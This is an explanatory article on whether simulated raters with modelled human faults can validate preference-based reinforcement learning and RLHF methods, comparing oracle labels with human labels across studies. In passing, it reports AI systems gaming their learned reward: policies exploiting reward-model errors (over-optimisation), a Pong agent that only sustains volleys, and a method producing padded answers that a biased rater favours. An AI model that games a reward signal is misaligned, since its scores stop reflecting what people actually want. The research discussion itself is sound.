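# Can simulated raters with modelled biases validate preference training meant for human feedback?

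## What is a simulated rater, and what would it have to get right?

In preference training, a rater compares two of an AI system's outputs and picks the better one, and training then makes outputs like it more likely. This suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a simulated robot's backflip. When the raters are people, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

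Much of the research on these methods uses a simulated rater instead of people. This is a program that picks between two outputs using a scoring rule called the true reward, which the experimenter knows but the learning method has no access to. The simplest version is an oracle rater, which always picks the output with the higher true reward. Other versions add human-like faults, such as noise or short-sightedness.

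### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the loop the form that is still the most common. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari games. The agent acts, and the system takes pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person watches each pair and marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or declares them impossible to compare. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict those choices, and the agent trains to maximise the reward model's score. The agent's changed behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats.

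Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model for Pong sometimes captured only part of the goal. In maximising that part, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley endlessly.

The steps are the same for language models, with answers in place of clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers the second answer. A reward model learns from many such choices to give any answer a single score. The last step adjusts the language model (called the "policy")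 to earn higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Because the reward model is imperfect, a policy that drifts too far may exploit its errors, scoring higher without giving better answers.

### From choices to rewards

A choice is only a yes or a no, whereas the policy trains on a number. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If outputs A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

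P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Suppose summary A has reward 2 and summary B has reward 1. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance of choosing A is 1/1.37, or 73%. If the rewards were equal, it would be 50%, and with a difference of 3 it would be 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving an estimate of who will win. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons, not absolute levels.

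Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring the difference from the raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the difference that best explains their choices is about 1. In real datasets, a hundred people seldom compare the same pair, so training combines evidence from different pairs, adjusting the reward model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the formula as a generative model of the rater's answers, which means that it can produce labels as well as explain them. To simulate a rater on the two summaries, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "A" if the number is below 0.73. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference training, multiplies the rewards by a "rationality constant" that sets how reliable this rater is. The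 rater picks the better summary 50% of the time when the constant is 0, 73% when it is 1, and more than 99% when it is 5. As the constant grows without limit, the rater becomes an oracle that always picks the better summary.

The drawback of using one formula both to make the labels and to fit them is that the reward model's assumption about its rater is true by construction, whereas with people it is a guess. Christiano and colleagues had already made one change to the plain formula. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

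### Why researchers simulate the rater

Human labels for a single training run can be inexpensive, but the number of runs makes human raters impractical. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing in the same run. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested four existing algorithms with and without an addition on nine tasks, with five repetitions each. Simulated raters labelled all 360 of these runs. The human part of the study had 16 participants and two tasks, which were chosen because an agent could learn them from few comparisons.

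Human feedback costs far more for language models. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data, delivered in batches over six weeks, at about $500,000. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulated rater from language models that labelled a thousand pairs for $6.

Simulation also makes experiments repeatable. In the 2017 study, each result with human raters came from a single run, while results with an oracle rater were averaged over three or five runs. One contractor strayed from the usual labelling schedule, which left a visible kink in the learning curve of a hopping robot. The team used only oracle labels when they removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered, so the Pong finding about collecting comparisons during training also comes from a simulated rater.

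A simulated rater also makes it easier to measure how much of the goal an agent missed, because the true reward function is known. Researchers can't observe a person's reward function, so this is hard to measure after training on human choices. Lee and colleagues divide the true reward earned by an agent trained on comparisons by the true reward earned by an agent trained on that reward directly. A ratio of 1 means that the two agents did equally well.

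That advantage limits where the technique applies. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues observe in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that true rewards exist for games and benchmark tasks, but generally not for the tasks that call for human feedback. They still want simulated feedback at the core of any evaluation, since it allows cheap, consistent and fair comparisons between methods. But they object that it is often used alone, without the fatigue, distraction, delay, misunderstanding and disagreement of real raters.

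Researchers often test preference-learning methods only in simulation. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithm on people other than the authors. Of the studies that did, only 41% included non-experts. The practice continues in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which evaluates its method with a synthetic labeller that follows the true reward, rescaled so that the average preference probability under the Bradley–Terry model is 0.9. The experimenters chose that figure rather than measuring anyone's reliability. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which tests its method on people as well as in simulation, calls the shortage of human evaluation "alarming".

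### Labels, rankings and effects

Whether a simulated rater is good enough depends on what it has to reproduce, and there are at least three candidates.

A simulated rater could match a person on individual labels, making the same choice when shown the same pair. This is the easiest property to check and the most natural reading of "realistic".

A simulated rater gets **the ranking of methods** right if, whenever method X beats method Y with both trained on simulated labels, X also beats Y with both trained on human labels. This may be all that matters to someone choosing an algorithm. Dubois and colleagues use it as their criterion of success, and say they aim to analyse methods, not to train a good model on simulated data.

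**The size and course of effects.** The simulation correctly predicts how much a method improves results, how many labels it needs, and when further training starts to do harm. This harm is called over-optimisation, and it occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulated rater to study overoptimization because they could not afford to buy enough labels from people. A large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always in favour of the one it scored higher, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels. As the policy was optimised against a small model, the gold score rose and then fell. When the optimisation consisted of generating many answers and keeping the one the small model scored highest, the gold score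 followed the curve d(α − βd). Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data.

A simulation can correctly predict that quality rises and then falls, yet be useless for deciding when to stop training if its constants are wrong. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Suppose that with human raters α would be 1 and β would be 0.25, so that quality peaks at d = 2. If the experimenter used a simulated rater and estimated β at 0.125, the predicted peak would be at d = 4. Training that far on human labels would lose the entire gain. Gao and colleagues say that the transfer of their synthetic setting to the real world still needs to be validated. Their main stated limitation is that the setup leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want.

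A simulated rater with accurate labels can still get the rankings wrong, and one with correct rankings can still get the effects wrong. In the invented example below, methods X, Y and Z each train a model once on human labels and once with each of three simulated raters. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the rater in that column prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed reference model's.

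| | People | Rater that favours padding | Rater with random slips | Rater with other tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice as people on single pairs | – | 95% | 67% | 60% |
| Win rate of X | 60% | 58% | 53.3% | 59% |
| Win rate of Y | 59% | 57% | 53.0% | 60% |
| Win rate of Z | 50% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Quality starts to fall after | 1,000 steps | never | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |

The padding rater disagrees with people on only one pair in twenty, but always on pairs where one answer is long and empty. Method Z optimizes hardest for reward, so it produces padded answers and moves from last place to first. Its score never falls, because the simulated rater doesn't penalize padding. The simulation therefore gets both the ranking and the course of training wrong, even though its labels are nearly perfect.

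The rater with random slips reverses a third of people's choices, whatever the pair. Its labels are poor, but the slips pull every win rate towards 50% by the same proportion, so X still leads Y and Y still leads Z. However, X's ten-point lead over Z shrinks to about three points, and the decline sets in too early.

The rater with other tastes rewards wit where people reward brevity, and often disagrees with them about a given pair. All three methods happen to improve wit and brevity about equally, so the average win rates are within a point of the human ones, and the decline starts when it does with human raters. But X and Y were only a point apart, and the simulation reverses their order. A simulation that reproduced every win rate exactly would also have reproduced the ranking, but experiments are never that exact, and methods worth comparing are often close.

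### Stand-in, grader, source of feedback

Non-human raters also do more than one job, and the standard for a good one changes with the job.

As a *stand-in*, the rater replaces people in an experiment, and the experimenter hopes the result will carry over to training on human labels. The rater should resemble people, including in their mistakes, because one that judged better than people would make the problem look easier than it is.

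As a *grader*, the rater compares the outputs of finished models. It needs to identify the better model, so human mistakes are no longer worth copying. Dubois and colleagues use the same simulated raters for training and grading, but randomly reverse a quarter of their choices only when the raters supply training labels.

As a *source of feedback*, the rater replaces people permanently. In this use, called AI feedback, developers train a real system on an AI model's labels, and no later round of human labelling corrects the result. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that many new teams choose AI feedback because collecting human data is such an undertaking, and that the proportions of human and AI preference data in the latest models are not public. It also notes that AI preference labels perform comparably to human ones in academic work, though leading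 laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The AI model's errors directly affect the finished product here, rather than simulating anyone else's errors.

A researcher can give a simulated rater some human faults and find that a training method works despite them. That result doesn't establish whether the method would still rank the same against other methods, gain as much, and begin to do harm at the same point if people supplied the labels. It also doesn't establish whether a test built around human faults is the right one when an AI model supplies the labels.

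## How do benchmarks give a simulated rater human faults?

Researchers who want a simulated rater with human-like faults often take one from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues. The studies it builds on had tested their methods on oracle raters. Lee and colleagues thought this was unrealistic because people err in many ways, so they wrote a short program, SimTeacher, that adds faults to an oracle. Five numbers control the program, one for each fault.

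### How SimTeacher labels a pair

SimTeacher compares two clips of a simulated robot, each 25 or 50 time steps long. The true reward function gives every step a reward. The program then works through four stages:

1. It adds up the rewards in each clip. If neither total reaches a skip threshold, it gives no label and the pair drops out of training. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth choosing in either clip.
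2. If the two totals differ by less than an equal threshold, it declares a tie, and the reward model learns from a label of one half for each clip.
3. Otherwise it chooses a clip at random, with a probability that depends on the rewards.
4. With a small probability ε it reverses that choice, to imitate an accidental error.

The probability in the third stage is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

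where R = r(H) + γ·r(H−1) + γ²·r(H−2) + … + γ^(H−1)·r(1), r(t) is the reward at step t, and H is the number of steps in the clip.

This adds a discount γ to the Bradley–Terry model with the rationality constant, here written β. The discount is a number no greater than 1 that makes the rater short-sighted. Lee and colleagues meant it to represent a person who mostly remembers how the clip ended. The last step of a clip counts in full, the step before it counts γ times as much, and so on backwards. With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight and the first step less than 1%.

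### One pair, six raters

B-Pref uses SimTeacher to make an oracle rater and five raters with one fault each. Suppose they all judge the same pair of three-step clips. Clip A earns a reward of 2, all on its first step, and clip B earns 1.7, all on its last step.

| Rater | Its fault | Answer on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A, since 2 is more than 1.7 |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A 57% of the time, since 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) is about 0.57 |
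| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A 90% of the time |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B, since A's reward shrinks to 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 |
| Equal | Equal threshold of 0.5 | A tie, since the totals are only 0.3 apart |
| Skip | Skip threshold of 2.5 | No label, since neither total reaches 2.5 |

Only Myopic consistently reverses the preference. The majority of three answers from Mistake would be A 97% of the time. Stochastic is much less reliable on a pair this close, but the majority of 101 answers would still be A about 93% of the time. A thousand answers from Myopic would all be B. This error is systematic, meaning it recurs for the same kind of comparison, so more labels do not average it out. Equal and Skip decline to choose but never pick the worse clip.

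Even Myopic reverses the order of only a few kinds of pairs. If a robot walks steadily and earns the same reward at every step, discounting shrinks the totals of all its clips by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The order changes only when the rewards are timed differently, such as when one robot succeeds early in its clip and the other late.

Stochastic and Mistake also differ in a way that matters for training. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which uses both, describes the Stochastic rater as unbiased but noisy on close comparisons. The Mistake rater is equally likely to get easy and hard comparisons wrong, and so produces labels that no reward function can explain. Suppose clip A is better than B, B is better than C, and Mistake picks the better clip 90% of the time. It then prefers A to B at odds of 9 to 1, and B to C at the same odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model these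 odds multiply, so A should beat C at 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. Mistake picks A over C only 90% of the time, so no set of three rewards fits all its answers. A reward function can fit Stochastic's answers because that rater follows the same formula as the reward model.

The thresholds of 0.5 and 2.5 in the example are arbitrary. Each task in B-Pref has its own scale of rewards, so Lee and colleagues set both thresholds at a tenth of the current agent's average reward over the length of a clip. If an agent averages 400 over an episode of 1,000 steps, it receives an average of 20 per 50-step clip, and both thresholds are 2. Both thresholds rise as the agent improves, so the rater becomes stricter.

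They made no such adjustment to β, which is 1 for the Stochastic rater in every task. But a β of 1 doesn't correspond to any fixed degree of human unreliability, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in the example by ten would leave the task and the oracle's answers unchanged, but Stochastic would pick A 95% of the time instead of 57%.

### What B-Pref found

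Lee and colleagues tried the six raters on four control tasks. In two, a simulated body learns to walk on two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped). In the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. They compared two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO updates the method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. Three of the B-Pref team developed PEBBLE. The main difference is that whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores everything the agent has done so far and learns from it again. Both algorithms let the agent explore before the first question, so that the rater has varied behaviour to compare. The team ran each combination ten times and averaged the middle half of the results.

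PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most of the tasks, with large gains on the robot arm. Both algorithms learned fairly well from Oracle, Equal and Skip, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stochastic, the raters that sometimes choose the worse clip at random. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains the reward model towards probabilities of 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%, made little difference.

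On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, Equal and Skip were more useful than the oracle. This is probably because an oracle reports every win in the same way, however narrow. It would give the same label to a pair with totals of 2 and 1.7 as to one with totals of 2 and 0, and the reward model would learn an equally strong preference from both. The reward model learns from a tie that the two clips are about equally good. If that is right, a person who sometimes answers "I can't tell" may be more useful than a perfect judge who must always choose, and it is a little odd to count Equal as a fault.

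Lee and colleagues gave each rater a single fault to isolate its effect. They acknowledge that real people may not behave like any one of these raters, and point out that other researchers could easily combine several faults.

### How the raters became a standard test

The poor results with wrong labels led other researchers to look for algorithms that handle such labels better, and B-Pref's raters were the obvious way to test new algorithms. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extended PEBBLE with a filter for suspect labels. The filter is based on the idea that a neural network learns general patterns before it memorises exceptions, so a label that contradicts what the reward model has learned from the others is probably wrong.

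RIME scores each label by −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The score is 0.1 if the model gave that choice a 90% chance, 0.7 at 50% and 2.3 at 10%. RIME then does one of three things:

- If the score is below a lower threshold, it keeps the label.
- If the score is above 6.9, it reverses the label. At that point the model had given the rater's choice less than one chance in a thousand.
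- If the score is in between, it leaves the label out of that round of training.

The lower threshold comes from a bound on the score of a reversed label. Suppose no correct label scores more than ρ. The model then gives the better clip a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the worse one. A reversed label must therefore score at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. If ρ is 0.1, a reversed label scores at least 2.35, far above any correct one.

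RIME estimates ρ from the labels it used in the previous round. It also adds a margin to the threshold, because the agent keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour, and the model can give even a correct label a low probability on unfamiliar clips. The margin shrinks as training goes on. On the Walker task, with 30% of labels reversed, the threshold settled at 0.97, so RIME kept a label if the model had given the rater's choice a probability of at least 38%.

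The filter depends on wrong labels standing out. Randomly reversed labels stand out as long as most labels are right, but a short-sighted rater's errors are consistent with one another, so the reward model can learn them as part of the pattern. The same can happen whenever the chance of an error depends on the two clips being compared, as it does in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

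Cheng and colleagues began with the Mistake rater, since it had reduced performance the most in B-Pref, and tested RIME on six tasks with up to 30% of labels reversed. On a button-pressing task, RIME succeeded 86% of the time and PEBBLE 50%, averaged over five error rates. On a running task called Cheetah, the two algorithms performed equally well. The team then tried the Oracle, Equal, Skip and Myopic raters.

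Their figures for PEBBLE show how mild the Myopic rater is:

| Task | PEBBLE with Oracle | PEBBLE with Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (reward earned) | 877 | 763 |
| Quadruped (reward earned) | 620 | 623 |
| Button Press (success rate) | 100% | 99.8% |
| Hammer (success rate) | 37% | 48% |

Only Walker shows a loss, and its results with Myopic varied widely from run to run. Random reversals did far more harm. When Cheng and colleagues raised the Mistake rater's error rate from 10% to 20%, PEBBLE's success rate at pressing the button fell from 93% to 22% with the same number of labels. These results don't show that systematic errors are harmless, because Myopic reverses only pairs whose timing differs, and these tasks may not produce many of them. Myopic is the only test of systematic error in the set, and algorithms can pass it easily.

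Cheng and colleagues argue that success with several simulated raters makes RIME more likely to succeed with real ones. They also tested it with five students who knew nothing about robotics. The students compared clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Each student saw clips from RIME and PEBBLE in shuffled order, without knowing which algorithm had produced them. Nearly 40% of their choices contradicted a reward function written by experts, about four times the error rate of B-Pref's Mistake rater. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 labels, and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

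This is better than the simulations would suggest. With 40% of labels reversed at random, RIME failed on Cheetah even with ten times the usual number of labels. The tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the students' errors were not random. They may have clustered on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm. Or the students may have had a sound idea of a good backflip that differed from the experts' formula, in which case many of their labels were wrong only by that formula. Cheng and colleagues list the gap between B-Pref's noise and real human noise as a limitation of their work.

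### The same faults in 2026

Newer studies still use these faults, often with changes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that researchers often add B-Pref's noise to make studies with scripted raters more credible. Their own simulated users score one clip at a time between 0 and 1, rather than comparing clips, and call a clip good if it scores above 0.5. For the noisy version, a program picks one of the five faults at random for each label. The milder of two settings alters 16% of the labels and the stronger 28%.

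Some of the faults lost their original meaning when they were adapted from B-Pref. B-Pref's Skip rater skips pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, but the new version deletes labels at random. The milder setting also keeps β at 1, though a score can be at most 0.5 above the cut-off. When the Stochastic fault applies, even a perfect clip therefore has only a 62% chance of being labelled "good", and few people would be that unsure about one.

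Kim and Choi (2026) apply all five faults to every comparison in *To Go Far, Go Together*, as Lee and colleagues had suggested others might. They simulate groups of 12 or 100 users who differ in the speed, energy use or height they prefer in a robot's movement. Their training method, CurriPO, satisfied users better than five alternatives in all eight settings, both with and without the faults.

But the noise can't have been much of an obstacle, because CurriPO's average score was higher with it than without it in four of the eight settings. One reason may be that Kim and Choi trained every reward model until it agreed with oracle labels on at least 90% of new pairs, so most of the damage from the noise was gone before the robot started to learn. A developer working with people couldn't make that check, because they would have no oracle labels. Both 2026 studies leave tests with real users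 to future work.

### What the raters leave out

Apart from chance, SimTeacher's answer depends only on the rewards in the two clips and on its settings. It isn't affected by earlier questions, the passage of time, or which clip came first. Simulating much of the human behaviour that Kaufmann and colleagues describe would require at least one of these factors, or more than one rater.

| Human behaviour | What happens to the labels | What SimTeacher would need |
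|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | They get worse during a session | A count of past questions |
| Learning | They get better as the task becomes familiar | A count of past questions |
| Response habits | The rater favours the first or last option, or repeats one answer to save effort | The position of each clip and the previous answer |
| Order effects | A mediocre clip looks better after a bad one | A memory of earlier clips |
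| Misunderstanding | The rater judges by the wrong goal | A second reward function |
| Distraction | They become inconsistent for a while | A level of attention that changes over time |
| Delay | They arrive late and hold up training | A clock |
| Disagreement | Different people answer the same question differently | Several raters with different rewards |

A general error rate doesn't capture when errors happen. If a rater's error rate climbs steadily from 5% to 15% as they tire, the average is 10%, the same as for B-Pref's Mistake rater. The Mistake rater spreads its errors evenly, but the tired rater makes most of theirs on the later clips, when the agent is already competent and the remaining differences are subtle. A general error rate captures misunderstandings even less well. Someone who thinks the goal is speed, when it is really a steady walk, will reverse every pair in which the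 faster robot is the less steady one.

Disagreement can also be far larger than 10%. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Ziegler and colleagues on language models, in which freelance labellers agreed with the researchers on 46% of items in a summarisation task. The researchers agreed with one another on only 60% of a small set of items. The two 2026 studies capture part of this disagreement by simulating users with different tastes. But each simulated user has one fixed taste, whereas a real person may answer the same question differently depending on the context.

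In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue or response habits in preference training. Anyone who wanted to add these behaviours to a simulated rater would have had to guess how strong to make them.

People also differ from the oracle in ways that make it easier for an agent to learn. They tend to give credit for progress as well as success. Kaufmann and colleagues think this is probably why human labels sometimes worked better than oracle labels in the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues. SimTeacher has no setting for crediting progress.

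Hard questions also take a simulated rater no more effort than easy ones. Researchers usually compare methods by the number of labels they need, and Kaufmann and colleagues object that this is unfair when one method asks harder questions than another. B-Pref may contain an example. On Quadruped, PEBBLE learned best when it asked about the pairs on which its reward model was least certain. The Equal rater also called a tie most often on those pairs, so a person would probably find many of them hard to judge. The advantage of choosing those pairs might shrink or disappear if it were measured in hours of human work instead of labels.

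## Do results from simulated raters hold when people give the labels?

In control and robotics tasks, an agent that learns from people's labels often does about as well as one that learns from an oracle rater's. Finer conclusions drawn from oracle labels are less reliable. Tests on oracle labels alone would have overestimated how well an agent can perform with 1,000 labels, and in one case would have led researchers to favour a method that came fifth out of six on human labels.

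In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on labels from people and on labels from simulated raters. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) say that the outcome depended on the task and that the 2017 study did not investigate why. Each of the 2017 results with human labels came from a single run, so some of the differences may have been due to chance.

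### One algorithm, two kinds of label

Metcalf and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot, the Walker, to stand, walk and run. They used a version of PEBBLE in which the reward model also learns how the robot's actions change its state.

People labelled pairs of clips in ten rounds, 20,000 training steps apart. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs. They could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, and the team discarded pairs where most people couldn't tell. The reward model learned from 100 of the remaining pairs per round, or 1,000 in all. After the last round, at 190,000 steps, the agent trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels. A second set of agents followed the same schedule with an oracle rater. In total, 2,033 people took part in the human labelling and gave about 280,000 judgements.

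A majority vote of 50 removes most random errors, so any differences between these labels and the oracle's are mostly systematic or come from the ties.

The scores below compare each agent with one trained directly on the benchmark's reward function. A score of 1 means both agents earned the same reward over that period.

| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
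| 0 to 190,000 | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

While new labels were arriving, agents trained on human labels and agents trained on the oracle's labels stayed within 0.02 of each other. After the labelling stopped, the oracle-trained agents did better on all three tasks. On the standing task, the agent trained on human labels hardly improved on its earlier average, whereas someone who had used only the oracle would have concluded that 1,000 labels nearly solve the task.

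The first round allowed a more direct comparison. The agents had only explored by then, so people and the oracle could judge identical pairs. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents for 20,000 steps on that round's labels alone:

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which people and the oracle gave the same label | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score with people's labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
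| Score with oracle labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

People's labels produced the better agent on every task. The high scores on running probably don't mean the robot could run, since even an agent trained on the true reward would have barely begun to learn how. But the running results do show that two raters can disagree on 40% of pairs and their labels can still produce similar agents.

### Why people helped early and fell behind later

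Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain the early advantage. In the first round the clips show mostly aimless movement, and people often called two of them equally good. The oracle never gave that label, because it requires the totals to be exactly equal. This fits B-Pref's finding that the Equal rater could be more useful than the oracle. The team could have tested the idea by giving their oracle a tie threshold, but did not.

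Their results also suggest that disagreement among people can be useful. Training on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement gave scores of 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 random pairs. Only the running score was higher, at 1.08 compared with 1.01. Training on the 100 pairs with the least agreement gave the lowest scores on all three tasks, so contested pairs seem to help only when mixed with others.

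Their explanation for the later rounds is that people guide an agent less well once its behaviour is close to the target, because the remaining differences are hard to see. In the last two rounds, people's labels did match the oracle's less often on walking, but they matched slightly more often on standing and running.

The agreement between people also counts against this explanation. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If people were struggling to tell the clips apart, we would expect κ to fall. The paper describes the labelling as getting harder in one place and suggests that it gets easier in another.

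People may instead have agreed on something that the benchmark doesn't measure. The oracle labelled clips with the same reward function that graded the agents, so if people had a different idea of good standing, it could only lower their agents' scores. Standing was the task on which people and the oracle agreed least throughout training, and it had the largest gap at the end. The benchmark also doesn't perfectly measure what the instructions asked for. The robot that people taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once. According to the formula in *Residual Reward Models*, the walking reward never penalises a robot for going too fast.

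People's standards may also have changed during training. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined scores that 50 people gave while watching agents learn. The same person often gave similar behaviour very different scores, especially in the two tasks that needed more exploration. They think people reward an agent for trying at first and later expect it to succeed. An oracle applies the same standard in every round. Metcalf's participants compared clips instead of scoring them, which should weaken this effect, but a reward model trained on all ten rounds could still receive conflicting labels.

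Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using simulated raters to develop methods and test their components. The experiment cannot fully support this conclusion because it included only one algorithm, so it could not show whether simulated raters rank algorithms the same way people do. Adding a second algorithm would have required new human labels, because each agent produces its own behaviour for people to judge.

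### Does the ranking of methods change?

Offline training reduces the human labelling this comparison needs. The agent learns from a fixed recording of behaviour instead of acting for itself, so people can label pairs from the recording once and researchers can train every method on the same labels.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected such labels from about 100 paid crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They combined three training algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) with two kinds of reward model. One, a plain network, scores each moment of a clip separately and adds up the scores. The other, a transformer, takes earlier moments into account and can give some moments more weight than others. The team trained all six combinations on crowd labels and on oracle labels, using 24 recordings of simulated robots that run or hop, navigate mazes,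 or handle objects.

These are the average scores for the running and hopping robots, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's:

| Algorithm and reward model | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, plain network | 74.8 (1st) | 51.9 (5th) |
| IQL, plain network | 73.7 (2nd) | 73.3 (1st) |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 (3rd) | 69.1 (3rd) |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 (4th) | 71.8 (2nd) |
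| CQL, transformer | 52.1 (5th) | 55.7 (4th) |
| CQL, plain network | 50.9 (6th) | 50.1 (6th) |

With crowd labels, the option that had won with oracle labels scored 21 points below the best one. The oracle results held up better in the other tasks. In the mazes and with the robot hand, IQL came first, CQL second and TD3BC third, whichever labels and reward model the team used.

The comparison between reward models changed more generally, across nine averages, one for each combination of three algorithms and three kinds of task. The plain network beat the transformer in five of the nine on oracle labels, but in only one on crowd labels. On average, the plain network led by only 0.2 points on oracle labels, while the transformer led by 5.2 points on crowd labels.

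Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer picks out key events in a clip, much as people do. The oracle instead adds up the rewards with equal weight for every moment, and the plain network is based on the assumption that raters do the same. Oracle labels may therefore make the plain network look better than human labels would.

These results are noisy. Each score averages three runs, and some of the transformer's wins are tiny, such as 56.1 to 55.9 for IQL in the mazes. The crowd labels were also unusually clean. The team gave the workers examples labelled by experts and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on an expert-checked set. On one driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The rankings still changed, even though these steps had probably removed much of the carelessness that B-Pref simulates.

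Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) had found a similar pattern in *Preference Transformer*, which introduced the transformer reward model. They labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs per recording themselves and trained agents with IQL. In the mazes, agents trained on these labels scored 49.4 with the transformer and 20.2 with the plain network, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 58.8. On the running and hopping robots, the scores were 83.7 with the transformer and 62.4 with the plain network. The transformer did well on oracle labels too, but the older reward models did much worse on human labels than on the oracle's, so a test with the oracle alone would have understated the transformer's advantage.

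But the two studies disagree about how large that advantage is with people. On the four maze recordings that both studies used, the transformer in *Uni-RLHF*, with IQL and crowd labels, averaged 51.1, close to the earlier study's 49.4. The plain network averaged 51.7, compared with 20.2 in the earlier study. The studies used different labellers and built the plain network differently, and either could explain the gap. So a ranking can change between two groups of human raters, or two versions of a baseline, as well as between people and an oracle.

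### Similar scores can come from the recording

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced VOTP in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The method needs only ten labelled pairs. It uses a video model to find similar clips among thousands of unlabelled pairs and copies the preferences across. Over seven recordings, VOTP averaged 78.6 with oracle labels and 75.5 with people's, only 3.1 points lower.

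An offline agent can learn a good deal from the recording even if its labels are worthless. Luu and colleagues also trained agents with every reward set to zero, which gives a baseline for how much the labels contributed:

| Recording | Zero reward | Oracle labels | People's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, mostly unskilled behaviour | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, half expert behaviour | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
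| Opening a door (success rate) | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Average of all seven | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

On average, oracle labels added about 24 points and people's labels about 21, or nearly 90% of the benefit. That is still a good result for the simulation. On the half-expert Walker recording, however, the agent did worse with people's labels than with no reward information. This may partly be chance, because scores varied by around seven points between runs. One odd judgement also has a large effect when there are only ten.

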